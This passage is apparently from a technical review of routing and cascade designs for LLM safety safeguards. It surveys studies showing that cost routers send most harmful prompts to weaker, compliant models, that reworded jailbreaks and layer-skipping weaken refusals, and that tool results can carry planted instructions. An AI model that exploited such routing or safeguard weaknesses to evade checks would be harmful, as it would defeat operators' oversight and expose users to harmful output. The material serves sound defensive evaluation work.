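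Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. They also explain why training the model and the deferral rule separately can fail, using an example in which the data contain two groups and an expert classifies one of them perfectly. A simple model trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. If developers train it together with the deferral rule, it can concentrate on the other group. The system then performs better, even though the model alone may do worse on the full test set.

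In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with the expert's. On a standard image task, the average gain was about 1 point, but it grew when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Joint training therefore seems to help most when a model lacks the capacity or data to do well on all inputs, so it is probably more useful for a small filter than for a large primary model.

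A combined system can also be unfair even when one of its components is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a hate-speech classifier with a simulated expert and measured the gap between how often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert. When the system deferred to the expert by comparing confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. With another simulated expert, whose own gap was larger at 0.084, the system's gap fell to 0.151. Their joint method didn't significantly reduce the gap, because its objective was accuracy. An operator who cares about fairness has to measure it on the whole system and include it in the objective.

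Later work extended the theory to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also notes that minimising the training losses proposed by Mozannar and Sontag and others may not find an error-free model, even when one of the chosen type exists.

Operators usually can't retrain the models they route between, but they can still choose the deferral rule. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied this case for a small model followed by a large one. They prove that a cascade should call the large model when

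$$\Pr(\text{large model is right} \mid x) - \Pr(\text{small model is right} \mid x) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling it. This matches the routing rule of quality minus cost, except that the cascade has already paid for the small model.

Most cascades simply defer to the large model when the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the best rule if the large model would help most on the requests the small model is least likely to get right. This condition always holds when the large model is equally reliable on every request, but it can fail when the large model is a specialist, when some training labels are wrong, or when there is distribution shift.

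Suppose a small filter receives two requests, one ambiguous but in plain language and the other written in cipher. The small filter has a 60% chance of being right about the plain request, and the large filter has a 95% chance. Both have a 55% chance of being right about the cipher. A confidence threshold escalates the cipher first, although the large filter is no more accurate on it. The better rule escalates the plain request because the large filter improves accuracy there. This problem arises when filters miss the same disguised requests, so shared failures reduce the value of both a cascade and a second layer.

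The best rule for deferring to the large model depends on that model's chance of being right, which has to be estimated before calling it. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the benefit of deferral from the small model's output. It did better than a confidence threshold in all three difficult settings and about the same in ordinary ones, but in one test a version of it fitted its training data closely and failed on new images. All their experiments used image classification. For safeguards, this is a reason to check a simple threshold against data on where the second model helps, and to replace it only if a learned rule still does better on new requests.

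### RADE, a score for the whole deployment

Learning to defer optimises a system with two decision-makers. RADE, from Abbas and colleagues, extends the idea to a full deployment with routers, verifiers, retrieval and human reviewers. Its name stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, and its objective is a net value per request:

$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda\,C.$$

Here $U$ is the expected value of requests that end in a correct result, $C$ is the expected cost per request described earlier, which includes everything from the first run to the price assigned to failures, and $\lambda$ converts cost into units of value.

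$C$ leaves out severe failures. Instead, the operator caps the probability of each kind $k$:

$$p_k \le \varepsilon_k.$$

Further limits apply to response time, exposure of private data and computing capacity. The operator compares net value only among systems that meet every limit. In the cost-setting example, harmful requests are 1% of traffic, so moving traffic to the weak model raises harmful answers from 0.10% to 0.25% of all requests. A limit of 0.15% would rule out this change regardless of the savings.

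Abbas and colleagues subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost favors systems that do very little. In their example, each correct result is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first system has the higher ratio of value to cost (20 against 9), but a sensible operator would choose the second, which has the higher net value ($0.80 per request against $0.19).

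The framework also includes a test for updates. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same requests and measures how often the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to escalating. This would catch many interactions between parts, but it can't detect when both versions answer a request and the new answer is more harmful.

RADE is a conceptual framework, and Abbas and colleagues present no deployment test of it. They leave the limits, prices and $\lambda$ as value judgements, and warn that operators have an incentive to set them leniently. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 requests, an operator would need roughly 300,000 representative requests without one, and a reliable way to recognise such a failure. RADE describes well what operators should optimise, but nobody has yet shown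 that they can estimate its terms accurately enough to choose thresholds with it.

### Tuning together or keeping the parts separate

Cognetti and Krishnamachari directly tested joint tuning on a pipeline with three thresholds, two for the prompt score and one for the answer check. With the original settings, the pipeline answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. They then searched all three thresholds together in steps of 0.01. With the best combination, the pipeline answered 3.8% of harmful prompts, still refused 4.0% of harmless ones, and sent 2.9% of prompts to the second check, down from 8.1%.

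Much of this gain came from replacing poor settings. A system with a single filter, a better threshold and no second check answered 4.6% of harmful prompts at the same refusal rate. The search also tried about half a million combinations and used the same 970 prompts for tuning and testing, which favours settings that fit those prompts by chance.

When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the pipeline's advantage over the single filter disappeared. Both answered 2.8% of harmful prompts, and the chosen pipeline didn't use its second check. Both refused 14% of harmless prompts, although the tuning had capped refusals at 10%. The test contained only about 100 harmless prompts, so the four extra refusals could easily be due to chance. The test gave no evidence that joint tuning helps, but it was too small to rule out a benefit.

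Other evidence for joint tuning is also thin. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for good combinations of system prompts and filter modes around a fixed model. Standard optimisation software found them much faster than an exhaustive search, but the experiment was a small proof of concept.

Separate parts are easier to audit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method that tunes one filter's instructions and certifies statistically that its miss rate stays below a chosen limit. The certificate doesn't cover the filter's miss rate on inputs that another filter has already let through, which may be much higher. But if a stack blocks whatever any layer flags, and the other layers don't change what this filter receives, the stack misses no more than this filter does alone, so the same limit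 applies to the whole stack. An auditor can therefore verify one filter and learn a limit on the stack's miss rate, though not on its false alarm rate.

Keeping the parts of a system separate makes them easier to replace, but a new part may not work well with the old thresholds. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a chain of filters in which each stage returns one of three results: block, allow or escalate. A stage escalates when its score is within 0.15 of its threshold. A developer can swap in a new classifier without changing the rest of the code, but if it gives more extreme scores, fewer requests will fall within that band and reach the expensive final stage. Thresholds also don't transfer well between filters. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety in Southeast Asian languages, found that two guard models performed best with thresholds near 0.1, far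 below the usual 0.5.

Some systems let their parts adjust to one another. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes checks that measure how often each model invents facts and send those rates back to the router. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) describes a threshold that training adjusts after each result to keep performance at a target. These methods can adapt to changes that would make a fixed setting outdated, but they need quick and accurate feedback, which safety systems often lack. A biased checker would also gradually shift the router's choices, even if nobody changed the router itself.

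Operators can combine the two approaches by giving each critical part its own audited limit and tuning the remaining thresholds together within those limits. Some designs already do part of this. The router SCRouter has separate quality models, and the filter cascade SAFETY SENTRY has a fixed refusal floor. The case for testing the whole stack is much stronger than the case for optimising it jointly, because the selection effect and the cost-setting effect follow from arithmetic. Operators should therefore rerun the full test after any change to a filter, model or price, on requests not used for tuning.

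## Experiments on where routers send harmful requests

The cost-setting example assumed that a router divides harmful requests between models in the same proportions as other traffic. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) measured the actual proportions for five routers. Three of the routers sent at least 90% of plainly harmful prompts to the weaker model.

Cost routing and refusal training therefore conflict, because the strong model's training does nothing for a request that the model never receives.

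### The share that reaches the stronger model

Kassem and colleagues tested three research routers built with RouteLLM, which learns from votes between pairs of answers. The training data combined 80,000 comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena with 120,000 synthetic ones judged by GPT-4. For the safety test, the routers chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set.

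The other two routers were commercial products on Amazon's Bedrock service. One chose between the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the other between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model | Easy programming problems sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 99.8% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 100% |
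| Language model classifier | 48% | 100% |
| Random choice | 50% | 51% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 69.3% | 24% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 10% | 7% |

Kassem and colleagues chose tasks that the weak model could do as well as GPT-4o. The research routers still sent almost every easy programming problem to GPT-4o, and the matrix factorisation router did the same with sums as simple as 15 − 62. The researchers conclude that routing depends on the category of a request and little on its difficulty.

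Mistral-7B complied with all of the harmful prompts and GPT-4o with none, so using the matrix factorisation router would produce harmful answers to about 96% of them. Choosing between the two models at random would produce harmful answers to 50%, and always using GPT-4o would produce none.

The gap was smaller for some disguised prompts. The router sent 94% of the persuasively reworded prompts to Mistral-7B, which again complied with all of them, but GPT-4o also complied with 60%. Better routing would have prevented some of these harmful answers, but not most of them.

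Each research router sent a smaller share of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o than of any other task in the comparison. If an operator lowered the router's threshold so that more requests reached GPT-4o, most ordinary traffic would probably move there before most of the harmful prompts did, and the savings would disappear.

The test used only 50 prompts, and its figures don't all agree. The table gives 4% for the matrix factorisation router, while a chart in the 2026 peer-reviewed version gives 2%, a difference of one prompt. The 69.3% for the Llama router can't be a share of 50, so it must come from some other count. These problems are too small to explain why two research routers sent over 90% of the prompts to Mistral-7B.

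The commercial results are harder to interpret. Kassem and colleagues don't report how often the Llama and Claude models complied, and Claude 3 Haiku may have refused most of these prompts itself. All the models are also old, so the shares are weak evidence about the routers that companies run now.

### Why a harmful request can look easy

The matrix factorisation router gives each model $M$ a score $\delta(M,q)$ for a request $q$. It estimates the probability that people will prefer the strong model's answer as

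$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) = \sigma\big(\delta(M_s,q) - \delta(M_w,q)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Kassem and colleagues describe this formula in an appendix to the 2026 version. It has no term for harm. A request counts as easy when the router expects people to like both answers about equally.

Many harmful requests are easy in this sense because they are short, use plain language and ask for something a small model can write fluently. Recognising that the model should decline is harder, and the router doesn't estimate which model is better at that.

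The votes could even train the router to send harmful requests to the weak model. If the strong model declines a harmful request and the weak one complies, the person may well vote for the weak model. If both decline, the vote is probably a tie. Either result lowers the router's estimate that the strong model will win on similar requests.

This explanation is plausible, but Kassem and colleagues didn't test it. They found that 45 of 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data, which suggests that the router learned the pattern from that data. However, they also wrote in the 2025 version that most of the AdvBench-related data favoured the strong model, which should have taught the router the opposite. They omitted that passage from the 2026 version, and the cause remains uncertain.

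Apart from these unintended errors, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, found that users can deliberately manipulate routing decisions.

The quality-minus-cost rule does not by itself cause the unintended errors. If the quality estimate counted a harmful answer as worthless, the same rule could send the request to GPT-4o despite the higher price.

### How SCRouter chooses a model and a length

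Zhang and colleagues changed the quality estimate in this way when they built SCRouter, a router for mixed traffic. They divide requests into two kinds. On a *utility query*, a good answer is correct and useful. On a *security query*, a good answer refuses a harmful request or resists malicious instructions. SCRouter chooses a model together with a *token budget*, a limit on the length of the response. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

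It first estimates how likely a request is to be a security query. A text encoder turns the request $x$ into a list of numbers, $z(x)$, and a small probe computes

$$w(x) = \sigma\big(v^{\top} z(x) + v_0\big).$$

The weights $v$ and the constant $v_0$ come from training on requests labelled 0 for utility and 1 for security. $w(x)$ is the estimated probability that the request is a security query.

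SCRouter then predicts utility and security separately for every combination of model and budget. A response may reach its limit before it is complete, so the router also estimates the probability $\pi$ that it finishes in time. Each of the two predictions has the form

$$\hat Q = \pi F + (1-\pi)\,T,$$

where $F$ is the expected quality of a finished response and $T$ that of one cut off at the limit. The distinction matters because half a solution to a mathematics problem is rarely useful, while half a reply to a harmful request is often still safe.

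Next, SCRouter combines the predicted utility $\hat Q_U$ and security $\hat Q_S$ using the probe's estimate:

$$\hat Q(x) = (1-w)\,\hat Q_U + w\,\hat Q_S.$$

It picks the model and budget with the highest value of

$$(1-\mu)\,\hat Q - \mu\,\hat C.$$

The estimated cost $\hat C$ depends on the length of the request, the expected length of the response and the model's prices. The operator sets $\mu$ between 0, which ignores cost, and 1, which ignores quality. Dividing by $1-\mu$ gives the earlier rule of quality minus $\lambda$ times cost, with $\lambda = \mu/(1-\mu)$. SCRouter therefore differs from an ordinary router mainly in how it measures quality.

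Suppose a router must choose between a large model with a budget of 4,000 tokens and a small, cautious model with a budget of 120. The large model has a predicted utility of 0.8, a predicted security of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5, while the small model has 0.4, 0.9 and 0.02. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the large model scores higher when $w$ is 0.05 (0.65 to 0.38), and the small model scores higher when $w$ is 0.95 (0.79 to 0.33). The router switches to the small model when $w$ reaches about 0.39, so a harmful request that the probe scores at 0.2 would still go to the large model.

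Cisco's cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first on security in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although it has only 8 billion parameters and the largest model tested had 70 billion. Mistral-7B was a bad destination for harmful prompts because it didn't refuse them. Another model of about the same size might have been a good one.

### SCRouterBench and oracle gap recovery

To test the router, Zhang and colleagues built SCRouterBench, which contains 38,869 queries. They ran each query with all 144 combinations of 12 open-weight models and 12 token budgets. Eleven budgets ranged from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and the twelfth gave the model no length instruction. With 2,753 further queries from sources the router had not trained on, the benchmark contains about 6 million scored responses.

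About half the queries test utility, in areas such as mathematics, expert knowledge and instruction following. The other 18,987 test nine kinds of security, but only 29% of these are harmful requests or requests involving cyber risk. The rest include tests of whether a model leaks private data, agrees with a stereotype, follows planted instructions or makes a correct moral judgement. A router can therefore get a good security score without being especially good at sending harmful requests to models that refuse them.

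SCRouterBench also has no category for harmless requests that look harmful, such as the student's question about a bacterial toxin. It therefore does not measure how often SCRouter sends such requests to a cautious model that refuses them.

Zhang and colleagues measure performance by *oracle gap recovery*. The oracle is a hypothetical router that knows in advance which combination of model and budget will do best on each query. If $R(c)$ is the router's performance at cost $c$, $O(c)$ the oracle's and $\mathrm{Rnd}(c)$ that of random choice, the score is

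$$100 \times \frac{\int \big(R(c)-\mathrm{Rnd}(c)\big)\,d\log c}{\int \big(O(c)-\mathrm{Rnd}(c)\big)\,d\log c}.$$

Random choice scores 0, the oracle scores 100, and a router worse than random choice scores below 0. If random choice achieved 50% at every cost, the oracle 90% and a router 74%, the router would score 60, because it would have recovered 24 of the 40 points between random choice and the oracle. The logarithm gives every doubling of cost equal weight, so performance on small budgets counts heavily.

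The scale starts at random choice and doesn't show whether a router beats the single model that would do best if it answered every request. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline.

### Results on known and unseen sources

The best competitor on familiar sources was the router from *R2-Router* (2026), which also chooses a model and a budget together but uses one measure of quality. RADAR, another router, did better than R2-Router on unseen sources. The table gives the oracle gap recovery of each router, and the SCRouter results are for the version with the largest encoder.

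| Router | All queries, known sources | Utility, known sources | Security, known sources | All queries, unseen sources | Security, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter | 60.9 | 52.9 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 48.0 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 15.6 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear version) | 39.2 | 44.9 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

On known sources, SCRouter scores 32.9 points higher than R2-Router on security and 3.5 points higher on utility. Both routers use the same encoder and choose from the same 144 combinations, so neither the encoder nor the set of combinations explains the difference.

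Predicting utility and security separately contributes most to the overall score. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two quality models into one, the score fell by 11 points to 49.9, only slightly above R2-Router's. They suggest that a single model fits the more common utility labels at the expense of security. This can't be the whole explanation, because utility queries make up only 51% of the benchmark. Security also covers nine skills, which may be harder for one shared model to learn. Keeping separate predictions but giving every query the same weight $w$ lowered the score by 6.9 points.

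SCRouter's security score fell from 72.0 to 47.3 on unseen sources. The probe identified 99.6% of security queries from known sources but only 74.2% from unseen ones, so SCRouter handled about a quarter of the unseen security queries as ordinary questions. The probe also misclassified 13.3% of the utility queries from unseen sources.

The near-perfect result on known sources may partly reflect how the datasets are written. Zhang and colleagues ensured that no query template appeared in both the training and test data, but every source did, so a probe could learn to recognise a dataset's style without learning much about danger. In another test, they withheld each training source in turn. The version with the smallest encoder did best, with an average of 54.9, although the largest encoder had done best on known sources. A larger encoder may fit the training sources too closely.

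The loss under distribution shift, when new requests differ from the training data, is serious because attackers constantly produce new kinds of request. R2-Router did no better than random choice on the unseen security queries, and several other routers did worse. SCRouter is the best of the tested routers for mixed traffic, but it is still too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Zhang and colleagues call it a cost-aware routing layer, "not a safety guarantee".

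All these tests used single questions with no earlier conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) notes that existing routers generally route each query in isolation. A person could spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, and SCRouter might give each of them a low security weight.

### Answer length and safety

The best token budget also differs between the two kinds of query. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, one model in the benchmark, utility rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the budget grew to about 4,000 tokens. Security peaked at 120 tokens, where utility was 40.5%. A safe reply to a harmful request is often a brief refusal, so a larger budget adds cost without making the reply safer. SCRouter can take advantage of this by giving suspicious requests a short budget, which a router that chooses only the model can't do.

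The scoring may exaggerate the advantage of short responses. In the toxicity tests, the score depends on the most toxic part of the response, so a longer response has more chances to do badly. In other tests, a judge may rate a harmful answer as safe if the answer breaks off before the dangerous details, even though the model hasn't refused and might continue if the user asked again.

Limiting the length of an answer also differs from limiting the reasoning that some models write out before answering. *R2-Router* treats the reasoning budget as a separate setting. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b on harmful goals that the model had to piece together from information scattered through a long text. More reasoning effort raised the share of safe responses at every text length, but with diminishing gains.

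In tests of a small Qwen model, *RAPO* (2026) found that the model devoted a larger share of its reasoning to safety when it successfully refused than when a jailbreak succeeded. This correlation doesn't show that adding safety reasoning would cause more refusals.

Other evidence suggests that whether a model will refuse is often determined very early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied several families of open-weight reasoning models. A simple predictor using a model's internal activations at the first token, before any visible reasoning, predicted refusal with a balanced accuracy of about 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

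These findings may be compatible. Extra reasoning could help when a model has to work out that a request is harmful, but make little difference when the harm is obvious. The 120-token result isn't a good reason for an operator to cut the reasoning budget for suspicious requests.

### Skipping computation inside one model

A system can also save computation within a single model. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and some designs let tokens skip layers that seem unnecessary. The component that decides which layers to skip is a kind of router, although every request goes to the same model.

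Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found that skipping layers can weaken refusal training much as using a cheaper model does. They tested two layer-skipping versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, on WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests written as jailbreaks. The full model gave harmful responses to 8.33% of the harmful prompts, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth and 31.25% for DiffSkip.

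Ordinary capability tests would give little warning of this. FlexiDepth scored 65.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 67.0% for the full model. It still refused most undisguised harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, its rate of harmful responses was 1.6%, up from 0.32%. The damage was greatest on jailbreaks, so developers would need to include them when testing a layer-skipping model.

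Li and Harris then restored the skipped layers at different stages. Restoring them only while FlexiDepth processed the prompt cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 41.67% to 9.6%, while restoring them only while it generated the answer lowered them only to 36.4%. But restoring them only for the prompt also raised refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest from 12% to 27.6%. Restoring the layers at both stages reduced harmful responses to 7.6% and refusals of harmless prompts to 7.2%.

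Which layers run matters more than how many. In a further test, where the model initially gave harmful responses 50% of the time, restoring layer 18 alone while the model read the prompt reduced that rate to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 had no effect. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, so the ranking of individual layers is uncertain.

Recognising harm also did not guarantee a refusal. A probe on layer 16 scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Of 200 harmful prompts, however, 62 got a harmful answer after a probe on layer 20 had detected the harm. SCRouter has a similar limit, because a correct probe helps only if the router then sends the prompt to a model that refuses.

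Li and Harris's own design, SafeDepth, trains the layer router with a separate signal for safety, as SCRouter does. The router first learns to skip layers while preserving answer quality. The second stage generates complete responses to harmful prompts, tests which changes to the router's skipping decisions turn an unsafe response into a safe one, and trains the router to prefer those changes. This stage reduced harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2% and false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%.

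SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth, but it still gives harmful responses more than three times as often as the full model on WildJailbreak. It also uses more computation than the full model there, about 5.3 trillion operations per prompt compared with 4.0 trillion, while FlexiDepth uses 7.1 trillion. The full model refused more often, and its responses averaged 123 tokens, compared with 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth. On school mathematics problems, where every model has to write out a solution, SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model, but its accuracy was lower, at 66.6% compared with 70.4%.

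A system that reliably identified harmful requests would therefore do better to run the full model on them and skip layers only on ordinary requests. This would leave some harmless users without an answer, since the full model refused 21.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.6% for SafeDepth.

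## Experiments comparing safety routers with one fixed model

SCRouter and SafeDepth try to recognise harmful requests and treat them differently from the rest. An operator could instead choose one model that refuses well and send it every request. In Kassem and colleagues' test on plainly harmful prompts, GPT-4o alone would have given no harmful answers. A safety router is therefore worth running only if it does better than the *best fixed model*, the single model that would do best if it received every request.

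Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, used public records of many models' answers to the same requests to compare safety routers with a single fixed model. They found that the conclusion about a router can depend on how researchers pick the fixed model.

### Picking the fixed model with the test answers in hand

Researchers usually tune a router on one set of requests and test it on another, but they sometimes choose the fixed model by its results on the test set. *LLMRouterBench* compares routers with a "Best Single" model, the one with the highest average accuracy across the test datasets. An operator can't choose a model this way, because nobody knows how each model will handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

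Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests in the long run. In a test of 100 requests, chance might give one model 7 harmful answers and the other 13. A researcher who picks the better model after seeing these results reports 7% for the fixed model, while an operator who has to pick before the test would get 10% on average. A router with a rate of 9% then looks worse than the fixed model, although it gives fewer harmful answers than the operator could expect from either model.

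The problem can grow when new requests differ from old ones. One model may reliably refuse weapons requests but reproduce copyrighted text, and another may do the reverse. An operator who can test only on weapons requests will pick the first model, which will do badly once people start asking for copyrighted text. A researcher who chooses after seeing those new requests will pick the second model.

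Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, studied this problem for accuracy. They prove that choosing the fixed model on the test questions understates, on average, the gap between that model and a perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. They then tested eight small models on four sets of science, common-sense, arithmetic and general knowledge questions. A perfect router would have gained 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points over the best fixed model. The best real router gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, which was 7.5% to 14.4% of the perfect router's gain. They also calculated confidence intervals that allow for having tried eleven policies, eight of which each used a single fixed model. None of the intervals ruled out a gain of zero.

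### Results with whole categories of harm held out

Bhatti and Vaddina's main test used HELM Safety, a public benchmark with answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two language models had judged every answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. The harm rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

Their router has a small classifier for each model, which uses the words of a request $x$ to estimate the probability $\hat h_i(x)$ that model $i$ will answer harmfully. These estimates are noisy, so the router blends each one with the model's average estimate $\bar h_i$:

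$$t\,\hat h_i(x) + (1-t)\,\bar h_i.$$

The router then sends the request to the model with the lowest result. When $t$ is 1, it relies entirely on the individual request. When $t$ is 0, each model has the same score on every request, so one model answers them all. Bhatti and Vaddina chose $t$ using only training data.

They divided the categories into five groups, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Each test therefore used kinds of harm that the router had not trained on. For small pools, they drew 200 random sets of models and averaged the results. In the table, the *hindsight choice* is the fixed model with the lowest harm rate on the test requests, and the *advance choice* is the one with the lowest rate on the training requests.

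| Models available | Hindsight choice | Advance choice | Router | Router compared with advance choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 0.7 points lower |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% | 1.4 points lower |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 2.4 points lower |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% | 3.1 points lower |

In every row, the router does worse than the fixed model chosen in hindsight and better than the one chosen in advance. With 44 models, it is 8.2 points worse than the hindsight choice and 3.1 points better than the advance choice.

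The hindsight choice is unrealistic because it reaches 0% only by changing models between test groups after seeing the results. In each of the five groups, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, but no single model did so in all five. The safest model overall gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the requests. Choosing one model in hindsight for all five groups, as *LLMRouterBench* does for its datasets, still gave a harm rate 2.2 to 8.4 points lower than the advance choice.

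### Where the router's gain comes from

A router can change the harm rate only on requests that it sends somewhere other than the fixed model. If $d$ is the share of requests it defers in this way, and $g$ is the average harm added per deferred request, then

$$\text{router's harm rate} - \text{fixed model's harm rate} = d \times g.$$

A negative $g$ means that deferral reduces harm. Suppose a router defers 10% of requests to other models, which answer 20% of them harmfully, while the fixed model would have answered 30% of them harmfully. Then $g$ is −10 percentage points and the overall harm rate falls by 1 percentage point. The equation follows from the definitions and holds for either way of choosing the fixed model, as long as $d$ and $g$ both refer to that model.

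With 44 models, the router used the advance choice for every request in three of the five test groups, so $d$ was 0 there. In each of the other two groups, it used one other model for every request, so $d$ was 1, and the harm rate was 7.7 points lower on average. Averaged over all five groups, the reduction is the 3.1 points in the table. $t$ was 0 in all five groups, so the router never distinguished between requests. The reduction came from using a better single model in two groups.

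The router behaved much the same way with small pools. The median difference between the router and the advance choice was exactly zero at every pool size. In a second run with two-model pools, the router deferred nothing in 91.5% of the 750 combinations of pool and test group, so the whole average gain came from the remaining 8.5%.

Bhatti and Vaddina also tested a simpler rule that picks the one model with the lowest average predicted harm on the training requests. This rule produced 98.2% of the router's gain with a pool of two models and all of it with larger pools. Almost all of the router's advantage therefore came from a slightly better method of choosing one model, which an operator could use without running a router.

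This outcome makes sense because the predictions were weak. Given one request that a model would answer harmfully and one that it wouldn't, the classifiers scored the first higher about 65% of the time on unfamiliar categories, compared with 50% for guessing. In simulations, a router that relied entirely on predictions for individual requests needed about 79% on the same measure to match the model chosen in advance when there were two models to choose from, and about 68% when there were 44. A text encoder with 8 billion parameters reached 69%, but Bhatti and Vaddina didn't run a router built on it.

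Deferral also did worst on the requests where choosing well mattered most. With three models available, the average deferral added 0.7 points of harm on requests that fewer than 15% of models answered harmfully, and 33 points on requests that 50% to 70% answered harmfully. This is partly because a wrong choice can't add much harm where almost every model refuses. But the pattern remained after Bhatti and Vaddina divided each figure by the average harm rate for its group of requests.

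### When routing did work

The router did much better when Bhatti and Vaddina split the same HELM requests at random, so that every category could appear in both the training and test data. The classifiers' figure rose from 65% to 86%, and the router beat even the hindsight choice by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 points. The advance choice was 0.3 to 3.0 points worse than the hindsight choice, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points worse when categories were held out.

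With two models, the average extra harm from choosing in advance is the share of pools in which the operator picks the wrong model, multiplied by the average extra harm in those pools. Under random splits, the choice was wrong in about 6% of pools and added 4 points of harm in those. Under distribution shift, with categories held out, it was wrong in 21% and added 20 points.

Routing could thus help an operator whose harmful traffic rarely changes. This may be true of routine abuse of a consumer service, where the same kinds of request come back every day, but it is less true of deliberate attackers, who look for requests that the existing safeguards handle badly.

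The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. A hundred of the 393 requests concern copyright, and removing them cut the extra penalty under distribution shift from 4.1 to 1.1 points for two-model pools. The sizes also depend on the judge. With 44 models, the model chosen in advance is 11.3 points worse than the one chosen in hindsight when either judge's verdict counts, but 9.2 points worse under the Llama judge alone and 1.2 under the GPT judge alone. The router's gain over the model chosen in advance falls from 3.1 points to 1.0 under the Llama judge and to zero under the GPT judge.

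Results on other benchmarks are mixed. Bhatti and Vaddina compared held-out groups with random splits on seven sets of harmful requests, which they chose by rules fixed beforehand. On three sets (HELM's main set, SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench), the advance choice lost clearly more under held-out groups than under random splits. On AIR-Bench, which has 87 models and 5,694 prompts, the loss with two-model pools was only 0.5 points, although they had predicted at least 2. On *LLMRouterBench*'s own data, choosing the Best Single model in hindsight made no difference with all 20 models available, so the practice seems harmless there.

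### What the lowest-harm model costs other users

Choosing one safe model can also mean refusing more harmless requests. Among the 44 models on HELM Safety, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and only seven models refused more. If the median model wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, this one would refuse about 8%, which would add roughly 3,000 refusals among the 99,000 harmless requests in the hypothetical system.

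The figure comes from prompts designed to sound dangerous, so it is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. The judges also disagree about which models are overcautious. Their two lists of the five best models on this measure have only one model in common, compared with three for harm.

A router could send suspicious requests to a cautious model and all others to a more helpful one, so that most harmless users would never have their requests sent to the cautious model. The harm figures don't measure this possible advantage. Bhatti and Vaddina's router couldn't benefit from it because the router minimised only harm and, in the main test, received only harmful requests.

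### Malicious text that arrives after the routing decision

An agent that uses tools can also encounter harmful instructions that its user never wrote. AgentDojo tests agents on tasks where tool results contain text planted to redirect the agent. A router that chooses the model at the start receives only the user's request, such as a request to summarise some emails, which is the same whether or not one of the emails contains malicious text.

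Bhatti and Vaddina estimated how much such a router could gain by imagining a perfect one, which knows how every model's complete run will end and picks a harmless run whenever one exists. In one comparison, five configurations of model and defence ran the same 949 scenarios. The configuration chosen in advance caused harm in about 2.3% of them and the perfect router in 0.5%, a difference of 1.8 points. In the other complete comparisons, the perfect router gained at most about 1 point over a configuration chosen in hindsight.

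The gain can't exceed two points because the best fixed configuration leaves so little harm to remove. A real router would gain less than the perfect one, since it can't know what text will arrive. Bhatti and Vaddina's classifiers did find a signal in the requests, ranking harmful cases above harmless ones 88% of the time on the same 949 scenarios. But tuning on the training data set $t$ to 0 in every test group, so the router didn't use the signal and served a single configuration.

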